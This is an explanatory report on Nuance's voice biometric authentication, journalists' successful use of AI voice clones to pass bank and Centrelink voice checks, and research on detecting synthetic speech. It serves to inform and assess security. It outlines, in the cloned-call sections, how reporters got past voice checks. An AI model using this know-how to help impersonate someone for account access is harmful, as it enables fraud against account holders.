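# Nuance voiceprint authentication and its vulnerability to AI voice cloning

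## How does Nuance's voiceprint system work, and who adopted it?

Nuance Communications, an American company owned by Microsoft since 2022, sold software that confirms a telephone caller's identity by voice. Banks, fund managers, phone companies and government agencies bought it to replace PINs, passwords and security questions. The software compares each caller's voice with a voiceprint, a stored mathematical model of one person's voice. By early 2018, Nuance counted some 300 million people using its clients' systems and more than five billion successful voice checks a year, according to Computerworld's *ATO now holds voiceprint of one in seven Australians*. In 2023, journalists used AI copies of their own voices to pass voice checks at a British bank and at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service.

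The software performs speaker verification, which means it decides whether a speaker is the person they claim to be. Speech recognition, the technology behind dictation, works out what someone said, regardless of who said it. The Conversation's *You're the voice* explained in 2014 that the caller first gives an account or tax number, so the software has to check only one voiceprint rather than search the whole database.

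In the early 1960s, a company promoted the word "voiceprint" for the idea that trained examiners could identify people from printed images of sound, much as they do from fingerprints. Language Log's *"Voiceprints" again* (2014) describes how that theory lost its standing in American courts. The comparison was still used in marketing in 2016, when Barclays extended Nuance's system to its ordinary customers and the bank's head of personal banking called each voice "as unique as a fingerprint" (Finextra, *Barclays rolls out voice biometrics for phone banking*). But a person never says a sentence the same way twice, so the software can only estimate how likely it is that two recordings came from the same person.

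### From a recording to a score

To enrol in VocalPassword, Nuance's product for passphrase checks, a customer says a fixed sentence three times. The phrase should contain at least two seconds of audio, according to Nuance's brochure *VocalPassword voice biometrics*. The software checks that the customer spoke the right words and that the three recordings match. These checks don't prove who the customer is, so the Australian Taxation Office also requires callers to answer questions about details in its records after the three repetitions (*Voice authentication*, 2021). Kopytoff (2013) pointed out in *Meet your new password* that someone who knows enough about a victim could in theory enrol their own voice on the victim's account.

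*Nuance – Politecnico di Torino's 2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation System*, by Colibro, Vair and colleagues, gives the fullest public account of what happens to the recording. It describes a research system that Nuance's researchers built with a university in Turin for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test. The commercial engines may differ from it in detail.

The system first removes silence and stray speech from the other end of the line. It then describes the remaining audio 100 times a second, using 25 to 60 numbers each time. Some of these numbers summarise how sound energy is distributed between low and high frequencies at that instant, which depends partly on the shape of the speaker's throat, mouth and nose. The rest, at least half, record how those values are changing.

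Ten seconds of speech yield tens of thousands of numbers, which reflect the words as much as the speaker. To separate the two, the researchers used a background model of general speech, made from a blend of 2,048 bell curves. For the best of their models, they fitted this blend to about 1,250 hours of recordings from about 1,800 people. The software measures how one speaker's sounds differ from the general pattern and compresses the difference into a list of 400 or 600 numbers called an "i-vector", which is essentially the voiceprint.

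A new call gets an i-vector of its own. A further statistical model, which has learned how much i-vectors differ between people and how much they differ between one person's calls, then compares the new list with the stored one. Its score is a log-likelihood ratio:

score = log [ P(both recordings, if one person spoke) ÷ P(both recordings, if two people spoke) ]

A high score means the two recordings are much more likely if one speaker made both than if two different speakers did. Colibro and colleagues ran five such systems, corrected each score for the scores other speakers typically get, and combined the five results into one, adjusting for background noise and recording length.

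Newer engines use neural networks for much of this work, but like older ones they reduce a call to a single number. *Adversarial Speaker Verification* (2019) describes the usual method. Developers train a network to tell apart the speakers in a large collection. When a person talks, the system averages the values in the network's hidden layers into one list and measures the angle between that list and the stored one. Nuance's entry for NIST's 2016 test, which Colibro, Vair and colleagues (2017) described, already included two models with neural components. Its later "Lightning Engine" runs on deep neural networks, according to a Nuance datasheet.

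### Setting the threshold

Someone then has to set a threshold, the minimum score for acceptance. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

In an invented example, the system scores each call from 0 to 100 and accepts any call whose score reaches the threshold. Ten calls from real customers score 58, 66, 71, 74, 78, 81, 84, 88, 91 and 95. Ten calls from strangers claiming to be those customers score 12, 19, 25, 31, 38, 44, 49, 55, 63 and 72.

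| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Real customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 65 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 75 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

At a threshold of 65, both rates are 10%, which is this imaginary system's equal error rate. Engineers like this figure because it sums up a system in one number, with lower being better. Few organisations run their systems at that setting, as Nuance noted in *Can cyber criminals compromise speech recognition systems*, so the figure does not describe a working phone line. A bank would normally set a higher threshold and accept that it will reject more genuine customers. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition* likewise recommends raising the threshold to verify identity and lowering it when the voice merely personalises a service.

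Two Nuance researchers worked out how to let the client choose. Mirghafori and Heck (2002), in *An Adaptive Speaker Verification System*, ran a batch of strangers' recordings against each customer's voiceprint and noted the average score and the spread. They then restated every new score as a distance from that average:

normalised score = (score − strangers' average) ÷ strangers' standard deviation

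If strangers average 40 against a voiceprint, with a standard deviation of 15, a call that scores 70 has a normalised score of 2.0. On a bell curve, 5% of strangers would exceed 1.64 and 1% would exceed 2.33, so this caller would pass with a client that accepts 5% of impostors but not with one that accepts only 1%. On a database of English digits, a target false acceptance rate of 0.15% produced an actual rate of 0.16%. On a Japanese database, where the strangers' digit strings matched the test less well, a target of 6% produced 9.08%.

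VocalPassword can update a voiceprint with audio from later calls, since voices age and phones change. Mirghafori and Heck simulated eight rounds of updating in which one recording in eight came from an impostor. Updating helped real customers a great deal, but with a fixed threshold the false acceptance rate rose from 1.10% to 4.23% because impostors' scores also rose. Recalculating each customer's threshold held the rate to 1.26%, but refused more genuine callers than the fixed threshold did. An impostor who gets in once may also add some of their own voice to the voiceprint.

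Such systems have performed respectably in tests against other people speaking in their own voices. The best single component of the 2012 Nuance–Turin system had equal error rates between 1.66% and 5.07%, depending on noise and settings, on recordings that nominally held 20 to 160 seconds of speech. The 2016 entry's rate was 8.1% on a test that the team called challenging. For passphrases, Language Log cited a rate of 2.47% for the best system in a study of 300 speakers in Singapore, but doubted that a conversational check on a couple of seconds of speech could do very well.

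Public descriptions of the technology cited how many voice characteristics it compared. Barclays advertised "over 100 characteristics" of the voice. The Australian Taxation Office claimed "up to 120", Computerworld reported "more than 140" for the same office, and Nuance cited "hundreds" in its own account of that project. These figures count the inputs to the comparison, not how often the result is wrong. More inputs don't necessarily improve performance. In the 2012 system, the component that took 46 numbers from each instant of speech outperformed those that took 60.

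### A fixed phrase or ordinary talk

Nuance sold two main ways of collecting a caller's voice. VocalPassword usually has the caller repeat the enrolled sentence, and it can run on an automated line without an employee. FreeSpeech checks the customer's voice during an ordinary conversation with an agent. It uses technology from PerSay, which Nuance bought in 2010, according to Speech Technology's *Barclays Deploys Nuance Voice Biometrics Solution*. Nuance (2013) announced that the comparison at Barclays took 20 to 30 seconds of talk, after which a silent signal told the agent whether the voice matched. If it did not, or if the customer asked for something above a set security limit, the agent went back to security questions, which the industry calls knowledge-based authentication.

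Everyone who enrols with the tax office says the same sentence, "In Australia, my voice identifies me", so an attacker knows in advance which words to produce. A conversation is less predictable. A Barclays spokesperson told SecurityWeek's *Barclays Unveils Voice Authentication for Phone Banking* that a recording of the customer would be effectively useless because every check involved some interaction with an employee. That is a fair argument against a recording, which cannot answer a question, but a much weaker one against software that can speak any sentence an attacker types.

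VocalPassword could also ask callers to repeat a random string of digits or words, which defeats a simple recording of a known phrase. SecureIDNews' *Australian welfare system implementing biometrics* (2009) reported that Centrelink's first system worked this way. By 2020, Centrelink callers were repeating the same fixed sentence as tax office callers. A fixed sentence is easier for callers but doesn't protect against such recordings.

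### Who adopted it

Barclays' wealth management division was Nuance's showcase customer. Nuance announced the deployment in May 2013, but *Barclays implementation of voice biometrics* (2014), its case study for prospective buyers, dates the start to August 2012. Previously, the bank's security questions took two to seven minutes, and 7% to 10% of clients failed them. Nuance reported in 2013 that 84% of customers had enrolled and that 95% of those were verified on their first use. A year later it reported more than 57,000 enrolled customers and voice checks on 65% of calls. Its figures for time saved are less reliable, because the case study gives both a 15% and a 60% cut in call handling time.

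Kopytoff reported in 2013 that Barclays clients could use the system to check a balance but not to transfer or withdraw money. Kopytoff also described customers enrolling by repeating a phrase, which does not match Nuance's account of FreeSpeech. In August 2016, the bank began offering the conversational check to all its personal customers in the UK, who could opt out. It built each voiceprint over two or three calls, according to Engadget's *Barclays swaps passwords for voice IDs for telephone banking*.

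The Associated Press' *Voiceprints being harvested by the millions* reported that Vanguard, the American fund manager, was using voiceprints with some customers by May 2013, and that by October 2014 tens of thousands were logging in with the passphrase "At Vanguard, my voice is my password". Nuance named Vanguard as a client in November 2014, in a press release that appears as Bdaily's *Organizations are using Nuance Voice Biometrics to make passwords a thing of the past*. Vanguard's security page offers "safe, fast access" by voice but doesn't name the supplier. Callers entered a social security number and repeated the phrase instead of answering security questions, according to Perficient's *3 Benefits of Vanguard's Voice Verification Feature* (2016), so a thief who already had the number only had to get past the voice check.

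The Australian Taxation Office became one of Nuance's largest clients. It launched VocalPassword in September 2014 and signed up more than 30,000 people in two weeks, according to Biometric Update's *More than 30000 Australians registered voiceprints with ATO in biometric authentication rollout*. It added FreeSpeech in April 2015 and had more than 760,000 enrolments by July, the same outlet reported in *Australian Taxation Office deploys Nuance voice authentication services in call center*. Enrolments reached 2.9 million in 2017, including a million from the 2016–17 financial year, according to iTnews' *ATO touts voice biometrics success*. The total was 3.4 million in February 2018 and 4.2 million by March 2020.

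The tax office said in 2015 that voice checks saved 40 to 45 seconds on a repeat caller's conversation with an agent. Later figures were about 45 seconds and then 48, which Nuance reported as "up to 48" in *Australian Tax Office deploys voice biometrics*. These figures are plausible, since agents had previously spent 75,000 hours a year verifying callers on about three quarters of nine million calls, or about 40 seconds a call. The claimed saving is therefore roughly as long as the old identity check.

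Centrelink had started earlier and grew more slowly. Its 2009 system cost 2 million Australian dollars and combined a Nuance engine with one from the Queensland University of Technology. After a pilot of nearly two years, the agency planned to recommend it to 60,000 more clients, according to iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics*. By March 2020, Nuance was supplying the system and Services Australia, the department that runs Centrelink, had 1.2 million voiceprints, according to iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million*. Callers used voice verification on 56,000 calls each working day in the 2021–22 financial year, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. According to a Guardian Australia investigation that CISO2CISO reposted, the service had 3.8 million Centrelink users by the end of February 2023,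 and more than 7.1 million people had verified their voices with the tax office.

Callers to Centrelink's self-service lines enter a customer number and repeat the passphrase, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*. No agent takes part, so nobody can notice that a caller sounds odd.

Nearly all of these figures come from Nuance or from organisations that had bought its product. They measure uptake, speed and satisfaction, which the buyers wanted to improve, not how well the systems resist attack. There was little public evidence on security. Vanguard told the Associated Press that it had tested siblings, twins and people with colds. Nuance conceded to Computerworld that a false acceptance was much more likely with a relative of the same sex and similar age, and even more likely with a twin. SecurityWeek repeated a BBC report that Barclays' trial had stopped several fraud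 attempts, but could not establish whether they were caught by the voice comparison or by a list of known fraudsters' voices.

### What a cloned voice changes

A voice clone is AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person. Its maker gives a speech generator recordings of that person, then types what the clone should say. The maker doesn't need a recording of the passphrase, because the generator can produce words the person never spoke. In one 2023 test, a Guardian Australia journalist got into their own Centrelink account using a clone made from only four minutes of speech, and less might have been enough.

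Twins were the hard case for this technology because their voices happen to be similar, but a clone is made to sound like the customer. Mirghafori and Heck acknowledged that a chosen false acceptance rate holds only if real impostors score much like the strangers in the test batch. In the invented example above, a clone that scored 86 would pass at every threshold in the table, and raising the threshold to 87 to keep it out would turn away seven of the ten real customers.

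## What did journalists get past with cloned voices?

Before journalists tried cloned voices on these systems, a twin got past one by imitating his brother. In May 2017 the BBC reported that its reporter Dan Simmons had opened an HSBC account and enrolled in the bank's passphrase check. His non-identical twin, Joe, then phoned the bank, and the system refused him seven times before accepting him on the eighth try. Separately, a BBC researcher failed the check on purpose 20 times in 12 minutes without being locked out.

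HSBC's system ran on Nuance's VocalPassword and FreeSpeech, according to *Voice Biometrics* (Bramley, 2017), a talk that one of the bank's contact centre managers gave at an industry conference two weeks before the BBC's report. "No usable authentication system, including biometrics, is invincible," Bramley wrote on one slide. HSBC told the public that the system was secure because each person's voice is "unique". After the test, the bank said it would block callers after three failed attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*.

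That limit matters a good deal because an impostor's chance of getting in grows with each try. If every try has a 10% chance of passing and doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting in at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three tries, 57% for eight and 88% for twenty. The chance would be higher if the impostor improved with practice, and lower if the imitation were wrong in the same way every time.

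### The cloned calls

Joseph Cox, who covers hacking for Vice, phoned Lloyds Bank's automated line in February 2023 and played sound files from a laptop instead of speaking. Cox had recorded about five minutes of speech and uploaded it to ElevenLabs, an AI speech company, using a free account. When asked the reason for the call, Cox played the cloned voice saying "check my balance". Cox then typed in a date of birth and played the clone saying "my voice is my password", and after a few seconds the bank accepted it. Several earlier attempts had failed, and Cox altered the clone before one succeeded, according to Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023). Cox told The Big Story, a Canadian podcast, that the project took several weeks, mostly because few companies could reproduce a British accent. One company quoted about $2,500 to enable it.

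Cox probably got past a Nuance system at Lloyds, although Vice doesn't name the supplier. Nuance supplied the system at its launch in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance voice biometrics* and FinTech Futures' *Lloyds Banking Group launches voice ID for telephone banking*, and customers were still saying the same passphrase in 2023. Lloyds could have changed supplier in the meantime.

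There is no such doubt about Centrelink, which Nick Evershed tested for Guardian Australia in March 2023. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* notes that Evershed's article did not disclose how many attempts he needed or which tool cloned the voice from four minutes of audio, though Cyber Daily described the tool as free. The newspaper's headline named the Australian Taxation Office alongside Centrelink, and other outlets repeated the pairing. The tax office used the same supplier and the same kind of passphrase check, so it may well have had the same weakness, but the account Evershed entered was at Centrelink.

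In *I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family* (2023), Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern described the third test of that year, which did not involve a passphrase. She had a producer gather about 90 minutes of her speech from earlier videos and upload it to ElevenLabs, where cloning cost from $5 a month. Stern prepared answers to the questions she expected and rang the credit card line at Chase, the American bank. The automated system asked for her name and address, and after the clone gave them, it connected the call to a representative. When a video intern rang and impersonated Stern, the system asked for further verification. The comparison is tiny, but it suggests that the system was checking the voice rather than accepting anyone who knew the address.

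Barclays had argued that a recording would be useless against a check based on conversation. Stern's call weakens that argument, because she could guess the questions and prepare the answers. But the questions came from an automated system, and a human agent might have asked something she hadn't prepared for.

It is less certain that Chase was using Nuance's software. Chase began using voiceprints for credit card callers in 2018, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Chase introduces Voice ID to credit card customers* (2018). In a privacy lawsuit, *Chaidez v. JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2022), a customer alleged that the bank's call centre ran Gatekeeper, Nuance's later cloud product, which combines voice matching with detection of fraud and synthetic speech. The plaintiffs in Midpage's *Turner v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024) made the same allegation. The claim remains an allegation because customers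 dropped two such suits in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft AI Subsidiary Critics Dismiss Privacy Invasion Suits* (2025).

In a later BBC report, *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl described getting into accounts at two British banks, Santander and Halifax, with a voice clone that an expert had made from a radio interview. The report is undated, but Weisman (2025) discussed the test in *Con Watch* in June 2025. Vahl first played the clone through studio speakers, then at home on an ordinary iPad, and both attempts worked. Halifax belongs to Lloyds Banking Group and launched the same Voice ID service as Lloyds. Santander's British system also came from Nuance, according to Biometric Update's *Nuance voice biometrics powers Santander Voice ID authentication system*.

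| Institution and date | Source of the voice | What else the caller supplied | Refusals before success | What the caller reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2017 | A twin's imitation | Account details, date of birth | 7 | Balances, transactions, an offer to move money between accounts |
| Lloyds, February 2023 | About 5 minutes of speech, recorded for the test | Date of birth | Several | Balances, recent transactions and transfers |
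| Centrelink, March 2023 | 4 minutes of speech | Customer reference number | Not disclosed | Self-service account |
| Chase, April 2023 | About 90 minutes of speech from earlier videos | Name and address | None reported | A representative |
| Santander and Halifax, by June 2025 | A radio interview | A call from the registered phone number | None reported | Telephone banking, past the identity check |

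### What a thief would have needed, and what they would have got

All of these calls required details besides the cloned voice, but most were details that banks and agencies use to look people up and that many other people already know.

Cox pointed out that data breaches and data brokers expose dates of birth, and that birthday greetings on Facebook reveal the day, leaving only the year to guess. The name and address that Stern's clone gave to Chase are hardly secret either. Centrelink's customer reference number isn't normally public, but the government prints it on its letters, so a thief could take it from discarded mail, as YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* noted. People also don't guard it as they would a password. Centrelink asked for little else. The Australian Government Architecture website tells people with a voiceprint that they don't need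 a PIN or answers to security questions, so the voice check provided nearly all of their protection.

The customer's phone was a more serious obstacle. Before it asked for the passphrase, Santander's line told Vahl that it recognised the registered number. A customer who rings from another number must give a personal ID or card number as well as security details, according to Santander's *Telephone Banking*. Vahl concluded that a criminal would need to steal the phone and keep it unlocked, which is difficult but possible for a thief who snatches it from someone's hand.

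Something similar may have helped Cox. A date of birth can't identify one customer among millions, and Vice's account doesn't mention an account number. Either the bank recognised the phone Cox was calling from, or the article left out a step. If it recognised the phone, a stranger with the same clone and date of birth would have had a harder time than the article implies.

No reporter described taking money out of an account. Cox could see balances, recent transactions and transfers, but told The Big Story that sending money from a Lloyds account might require further verification. Chase told Stern that customers must provide more information to complete transactions. The Centrelink account was probably the most useful to a thief. It held payment records and bank details, and whoever controlled it could order replacement healthcare and concession cards, according to YourLifeChoices.

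Viewing an account can help a criminal even if they can't move money from it. A woman had told Vahl's radio programme that she believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions. A fraudster could use a voice clone to get those details from the bank's automated line and then ring the customer.

### How the institutions replied

Lloyds told Vice that Voice ID was optional and more secure than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods". The bank said it used layered security, knew about synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures. It said it had seen no case of anyone using a synthetic voice to defraud its customers, and it credited Voice ID with a significant fall in telephone banking fraud.

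Cox partly accepted this. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords, was far more common than voice cloning, so most customers were probably better off with the voice check. Cox thought that might not hold for public figures, whose voices are easy to find online. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, disagreed and told Vice that organisations should switch as soon as possible to multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from an app.

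Voice checks could plausibly work better than security questions against ordinary fraud and still fail against a good clone, so the bank's reply doesn't really answer the test. Its statement that it had seen no such fraud is also weaker than it sounds, because a system that accepts a clone records a successful check by the real customer. The bank would find out only if another control caught the call or the customer noticed something wrong and complained.

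Services Australia defended Centrelink's system more firmly. According to YourLifeChoices, its spokesman Hank Jongen called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method" and said the department scanned for threats and ran extra tests when it saw something unusual in how a customer used the system. Cyber Daily reported the week after Evershed's article that the department still told customers on its website that the system "can tell when someone is pretending to be you or using a recording". Nuance referred the newspaper to a blog post about its detection rates for synthetic speech.

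In May 2023 the chairman of the US Senate Banking Committee (2023) cited the Vice, Wall Street Journal and twin tests in a letter asking TD Bank how it was dealing with the threat from AI. Six large banks received such letters. In July four senators wrote to the federal consumer finance regulator that the banks' answers showed no "uniform and robust approach" to detecting and preventing AI-driven threats (Senate Banking Committee, 2023).

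After Vahl's clone got into Halifax, the bank replied in nearly the same words Lloyds had used with Vice. Any countermeasures the group had added by then did not stop this clone. Santander also said that it had seen no fraud resulting from Voice ID and that the check was more secure than knowledge-based methods.

### What can a handful of successes prove?

Santander tells customers that Voice ID will detect impersonators and recordings, and Services Australia made much the same promise. Evershed's and Vahl's calls show that these statements are false as written, because a single success is enough to disprove them. Vladimiro Sassone, a security researcher at the University of Southampton, raised a problem for customers in 2017, when he asked the BBC how a customer could prove that a mimic or a computer had made a call if the bank insisted that its system was perfect.

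The tests can't establish how often a clone would succeed. Joe Simmons passed once in eight tries. If every try had the same chance of passing, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 0.3% to 41%. No such range can be calculated for the clones, because Cox didn't give the number of failures and changed the clone along the way, and Evershed didn't disclose his attempts at all. Other journalists may also have tried and failed without writing about it, since a bank correctly refusing a clone is not much of a story.

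The callers also had advantages that a criminal would lack. Each cloned voice belonged to the account holder, who consented to the cloning and knew the right personal details. Cox made a high-quality recording for the test. Biometric Update noted that location checks might stop many fraudsters but wouldn't stop the account holder. Vahl used the registered phone, and a reporter calling from home on a familiar phone could pass all of a bank's other security checks without trying to, including ones that might stop a stranger on an unfamiliar phone in another city.

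A thief could have some of these advantages too. Stern and Vahl both used audio from their ordinary work, and anyone could collect similar material from a politician, a podcaster or a YouTuber. The consent check at ElevenLabs was also weak, since Stern only had to click a button confirming that she had the necessary rights to clone her voice and wouldn't use the clone for fraud. A thief targeting a private person who has posted little audio would first have to get a recording. Cox suggested that a scammer could call the victim and keep them talking for five minutes, but had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

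A proper estimate of the risk would need clones of many people, a fixed number of attempts for each, and a record of every refusal. It would also need calls from phones the bank had no record of, to separate the strength of the voice check from that of the other security checks.

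## Can the systems tell a cloned voice from a live one?

Comparing a caller with a voiceprint is a poor way to detect a cloned voice, because the clone's maker built it from the customer's own speech. Even if a threshold keeps out nearly every stranger, engineers can't infer from that how many clones would get through.

The organisers of ASVspoof, a series of research contests in detecting fake speech, built a reference speaker verification system for the fifth contest. Its equal error rate was about 5% when the impostors were other people using their own voices, and much higher against synthetic speech, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024).

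### How often clones match

A laboratory study gives some idea of how often clones succeed, which the journalists' calls couldn't show. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. They gave 20 minutes of each person's speech to three open-source cloning systems. Two turn text into speech, and the third changes a recording of one person speaking into another person's voice. Each system produced 20 minutes of cloned speech per person.

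The researchers set their verifier to a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, so that only one stranger in 10,000 would pass. Voices from the three cloning systems passed 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time, all more than 4,000 times the rate for strangers.

An even stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. Two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 on the verifier's similarity scale. The clones averaged 0.56, 0.60 and 0.68, so a threshold high enough to stop the best of them would also reject many real customers.

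Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that clones can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", but the verifier they describe is a research model that they trained on public recordings, using the same basic design as ASVspoof's reference system. They did not test Nuance's product, and their experiment involved no phone calls. They also had five times as much speech from each person as Evershed used against Centrelink. The bypass rates show that a verifier can be excellent at rejecting strangers and bad at rejecting clones, but the rates don't estimate the risk at any particular bank.

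### Nuance's second test

Synthetic speech detection is a separate test that checks whether a machine produced the audio, regardless of whose voice it is. Developers train the software on genuine and synthetic recordings until it can detect small differences between them, including some that people can't hear. It then scores each new call, and the operator again has to choose a threshold. A clone that matches the voiceprint perfectly may still fail this test, but a genuine caller may also fail it, which is a false alarm.

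In a 2024 post, Nuance wrote that a voice biometric engine on its own "may be vulnerable to synthetic voice attacks", and advised organisations to avoid any voice authentication without strong synthetic speech detection. Biometric Update's *Synthetic voice biometrics are a shifty chorus of fraud* covers a 2023 talk in which Víctor Gomis, a former Nuance sales specialist who had moved to Microsoft, described Nuance's own product, Gatekeeper. It compares the caller's voice with the voiceprint, looks for signs of synthetic speech, checks whether a loudspeaker is playing the audio, and locks the voiceprint after several failed attempts.

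Nuance published its main figures in February 2023, the same month Cox got into the Lloyds account. In *How Gatekeeper biometric authentication detects and beats synthetic voices*, Beranek (2023) wrote that the company had released its first detector in 2014 and that recent work with Microsoft researchers had raised its detection rate to 86%. Beranek, who ran Nuance's security and biometrics business, described the latest speech generators as "still at the research stage", although Cox needed only a free account with a commercial service.

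For the remaining 14%, Beranek pointed to ConversationPrint, a feature that compares a caller's word choice, grammar and sentence structure with the customer's usual speech. Voice matching, synthetic speech detection and ConversationPrint together were supposed to catch 99% of synthetic voices. To reach that figure, voice matching and ConversationPrint would have to stop 13 of every 14 clones the detector missed.

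A fixed passphrase, such as Centrelink's, gives ConversationPrint almost no choice of words or grammar to analyse. This suggests that the 99% figure applies, at best, to calls in which the customer talks freely, though Beranek did not give separate results for passphrase and conversational checks. Gomis also described ConversationPrint as an add-on, so a client could have had Gatekeeper without it.

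Beranek did not say which cloning systems Nuance had tested or how many recordings it had used. More seriously, he did not give the false alarm rate, which is how often the software flags real customers. A detection rate means little without it, because a detector that flagged every call would catch 100% of clones and be useless.

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI published samples from Voice Engine, a speech generator that can copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, and urged institutions to phase out voice authentication for sensitive accounts. Nuance ran samples through Gatekeeper and, in a post that year, published only one result: a synthetic speech score of 932 out of 1,000 and an overall risk score of 804 out of 1,000, high enough to trigger a "suspected fraud" alert. Nuance reported similar results from later tests but did not say how many it had run.

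That is decent evidence that Gatekeeper could recognise at least some output from a generator that was new at the time. But Nuance gave no scores for genuine callers, so an outsider can't tell how unusual 932 is. Nuance also didn't say whether it sent the samples over a phone line.

The published figures also don't explain why Evershed's clone passed Centrelink's voice check the month after Beranek's post. Either the phone line had no working synthetic speech detector or the detector missed the clone, and the coverage doesn't establish which.

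### What the percentages would mean on a phone line

If a detector misses 14% of cloned calls and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts escapes detection is 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. If the detector misses only 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Nuance's two figures therefore imply very different risks for anyone running a passphrase line.

The real chance may be lower, because recordings from one clone are likely to share the same flaws. A clone that escapes detection must also match the voiceprint. Locking the account after three attempts lowers the 53% to 36%.

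False alarms are a bigger practical problem because almost all calls are genuine. Suppose a bank receives a million genuine calls and 100 cloned ones, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls. That makes 10,000 false alarms. Even if the detector catches every clone, only 100 of its 10,100 alarms, or under 1%, will be real attacks. At Nuance's 86% detection rate, 86 of 10,086 alarms would be real attacks.

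At the rate Services Australia reported for 2021–22, Centrelink callers would make a million voice checks in about 18 working days. A 1% false alarm rate would mean some 560 wrongly flagged callers a day. Staff could not treat them all as criminals and would probably send most of them back to security questions. For half the alarms in this example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

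### Results from ASVspoof 5

Outside Nuance, researchers have tested detectors much more openly. The ASVspoof 5 challenge drew 53 teams. Its main test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 synthetic ones. The organisers and their partners made the synthetic recordings using 16 types of attack that did not appear in the training data, some of them designed to fool detectors or voice-verification systems.

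Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best team that trained only on the organisers' data reached 8.61%. Other teams could start from large models already trained on huge collections of speech, and the best of these teams reached 2.59%.

The 2.59% equal error rate assumes the ideal threshold, which can be found only by knowing which recordings are fake. A bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. The organisers also tested the systems with a threshold set in advance, at about −0.64 on a scale where higher scores mean "more likely genuine". The winning system's scores ran from 0 to 1, so it accepted every recording, including all the fakes.

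The fault was in the scale of the scores rather than in the detector's ability to separate real from fake. A second paper, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), showed that a simple mathematical conversion of the scores largely fixed it. The third-place team had calibrated its scores from the start, and its system worked nearly as well at the preset threshold as at the ideal one. Still, a buyer who saw only the equal error rates would have picked the system that let everything through.

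The contest also tested verification and detection together. The organisers used a score that counts refused customers, accepted strangers and accepted fakes, where lower is better. Their verifier scored 0.69 without a detector and 0.68 with a weak one, so the weak detector made almost no difference. The best combined system scored 0.08. Adding a detector can therefore work very well, but a bank learns little about its protection from knowing only that its supplier has one.

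### Phone lines and noise

Most recordings in these contests began as clear audio, but banks receive their customers' voices over the phone. Traditional phone lines remove all sound above 4 kHz. Networks also compress speech with codecs, programs that save bandwidth by discarding detail, which may include the traces a detector needs.

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, built a simple detector from 36 measurements of each recording, such as its pitch and energy, and trained it on clean audio. Its equal error rate was 9.5% on clean recordings and 23.5% on a test with phone and internet codecs. The second test also used unfamiliar synthesizers, so compression alone can't explain the increase. The error rate varied by 13.1 percentage points across that test's seven transmission conditions, which is a better guide to the effect of compression.

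The researchers then kept only four measurements, all of the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. This version varied by only 3.4 points between conditions, but its rate on clean audio was worse, at 17.0%, and its 22.9% on the harder test was hardly an improvement. They proposed using it to help explain a detector's decisions and did not recommend using it alone.

Larger neural detectors handle compression better. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), one such system's equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 varied more with the software used to make the fake (0.48% to 7.74% across attack types) than with the codec used to compress the audio (2.88% to 4.48%).

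Compression can also make detectors mistake genuine speech for fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) traces a detector's poor results on ASVspoof 5 to genuine recordings that had gone through codecs, though it caught nearly all the fakes. On a bank's phone line, such errors would be false alarms about real customers, which are already the main problem in the million-call example.

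Some newer codecs may make cloned voices even harder to detect, because they use a neural network to rebuild the speech at the other end, which can leave the same traces in a genuine voice as in a synthetic one. Wang and colleagues found that a neural codec was the hardest condition in ASVspoof 5, followed by ordinary codecs at telephone quality. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also reports a sharper loss of accuracy with neural codecs than with conventional ones.

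Background noise is easier to prepare for. When Hong and colleagues added noise at a tenth of the speech's power, their detector's equal error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. After they added noisy recordings to its training data, the rate on noisy speech was 2.55%. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) report that simulated room echo also raised the error rates of three leading open detectors, by about half.

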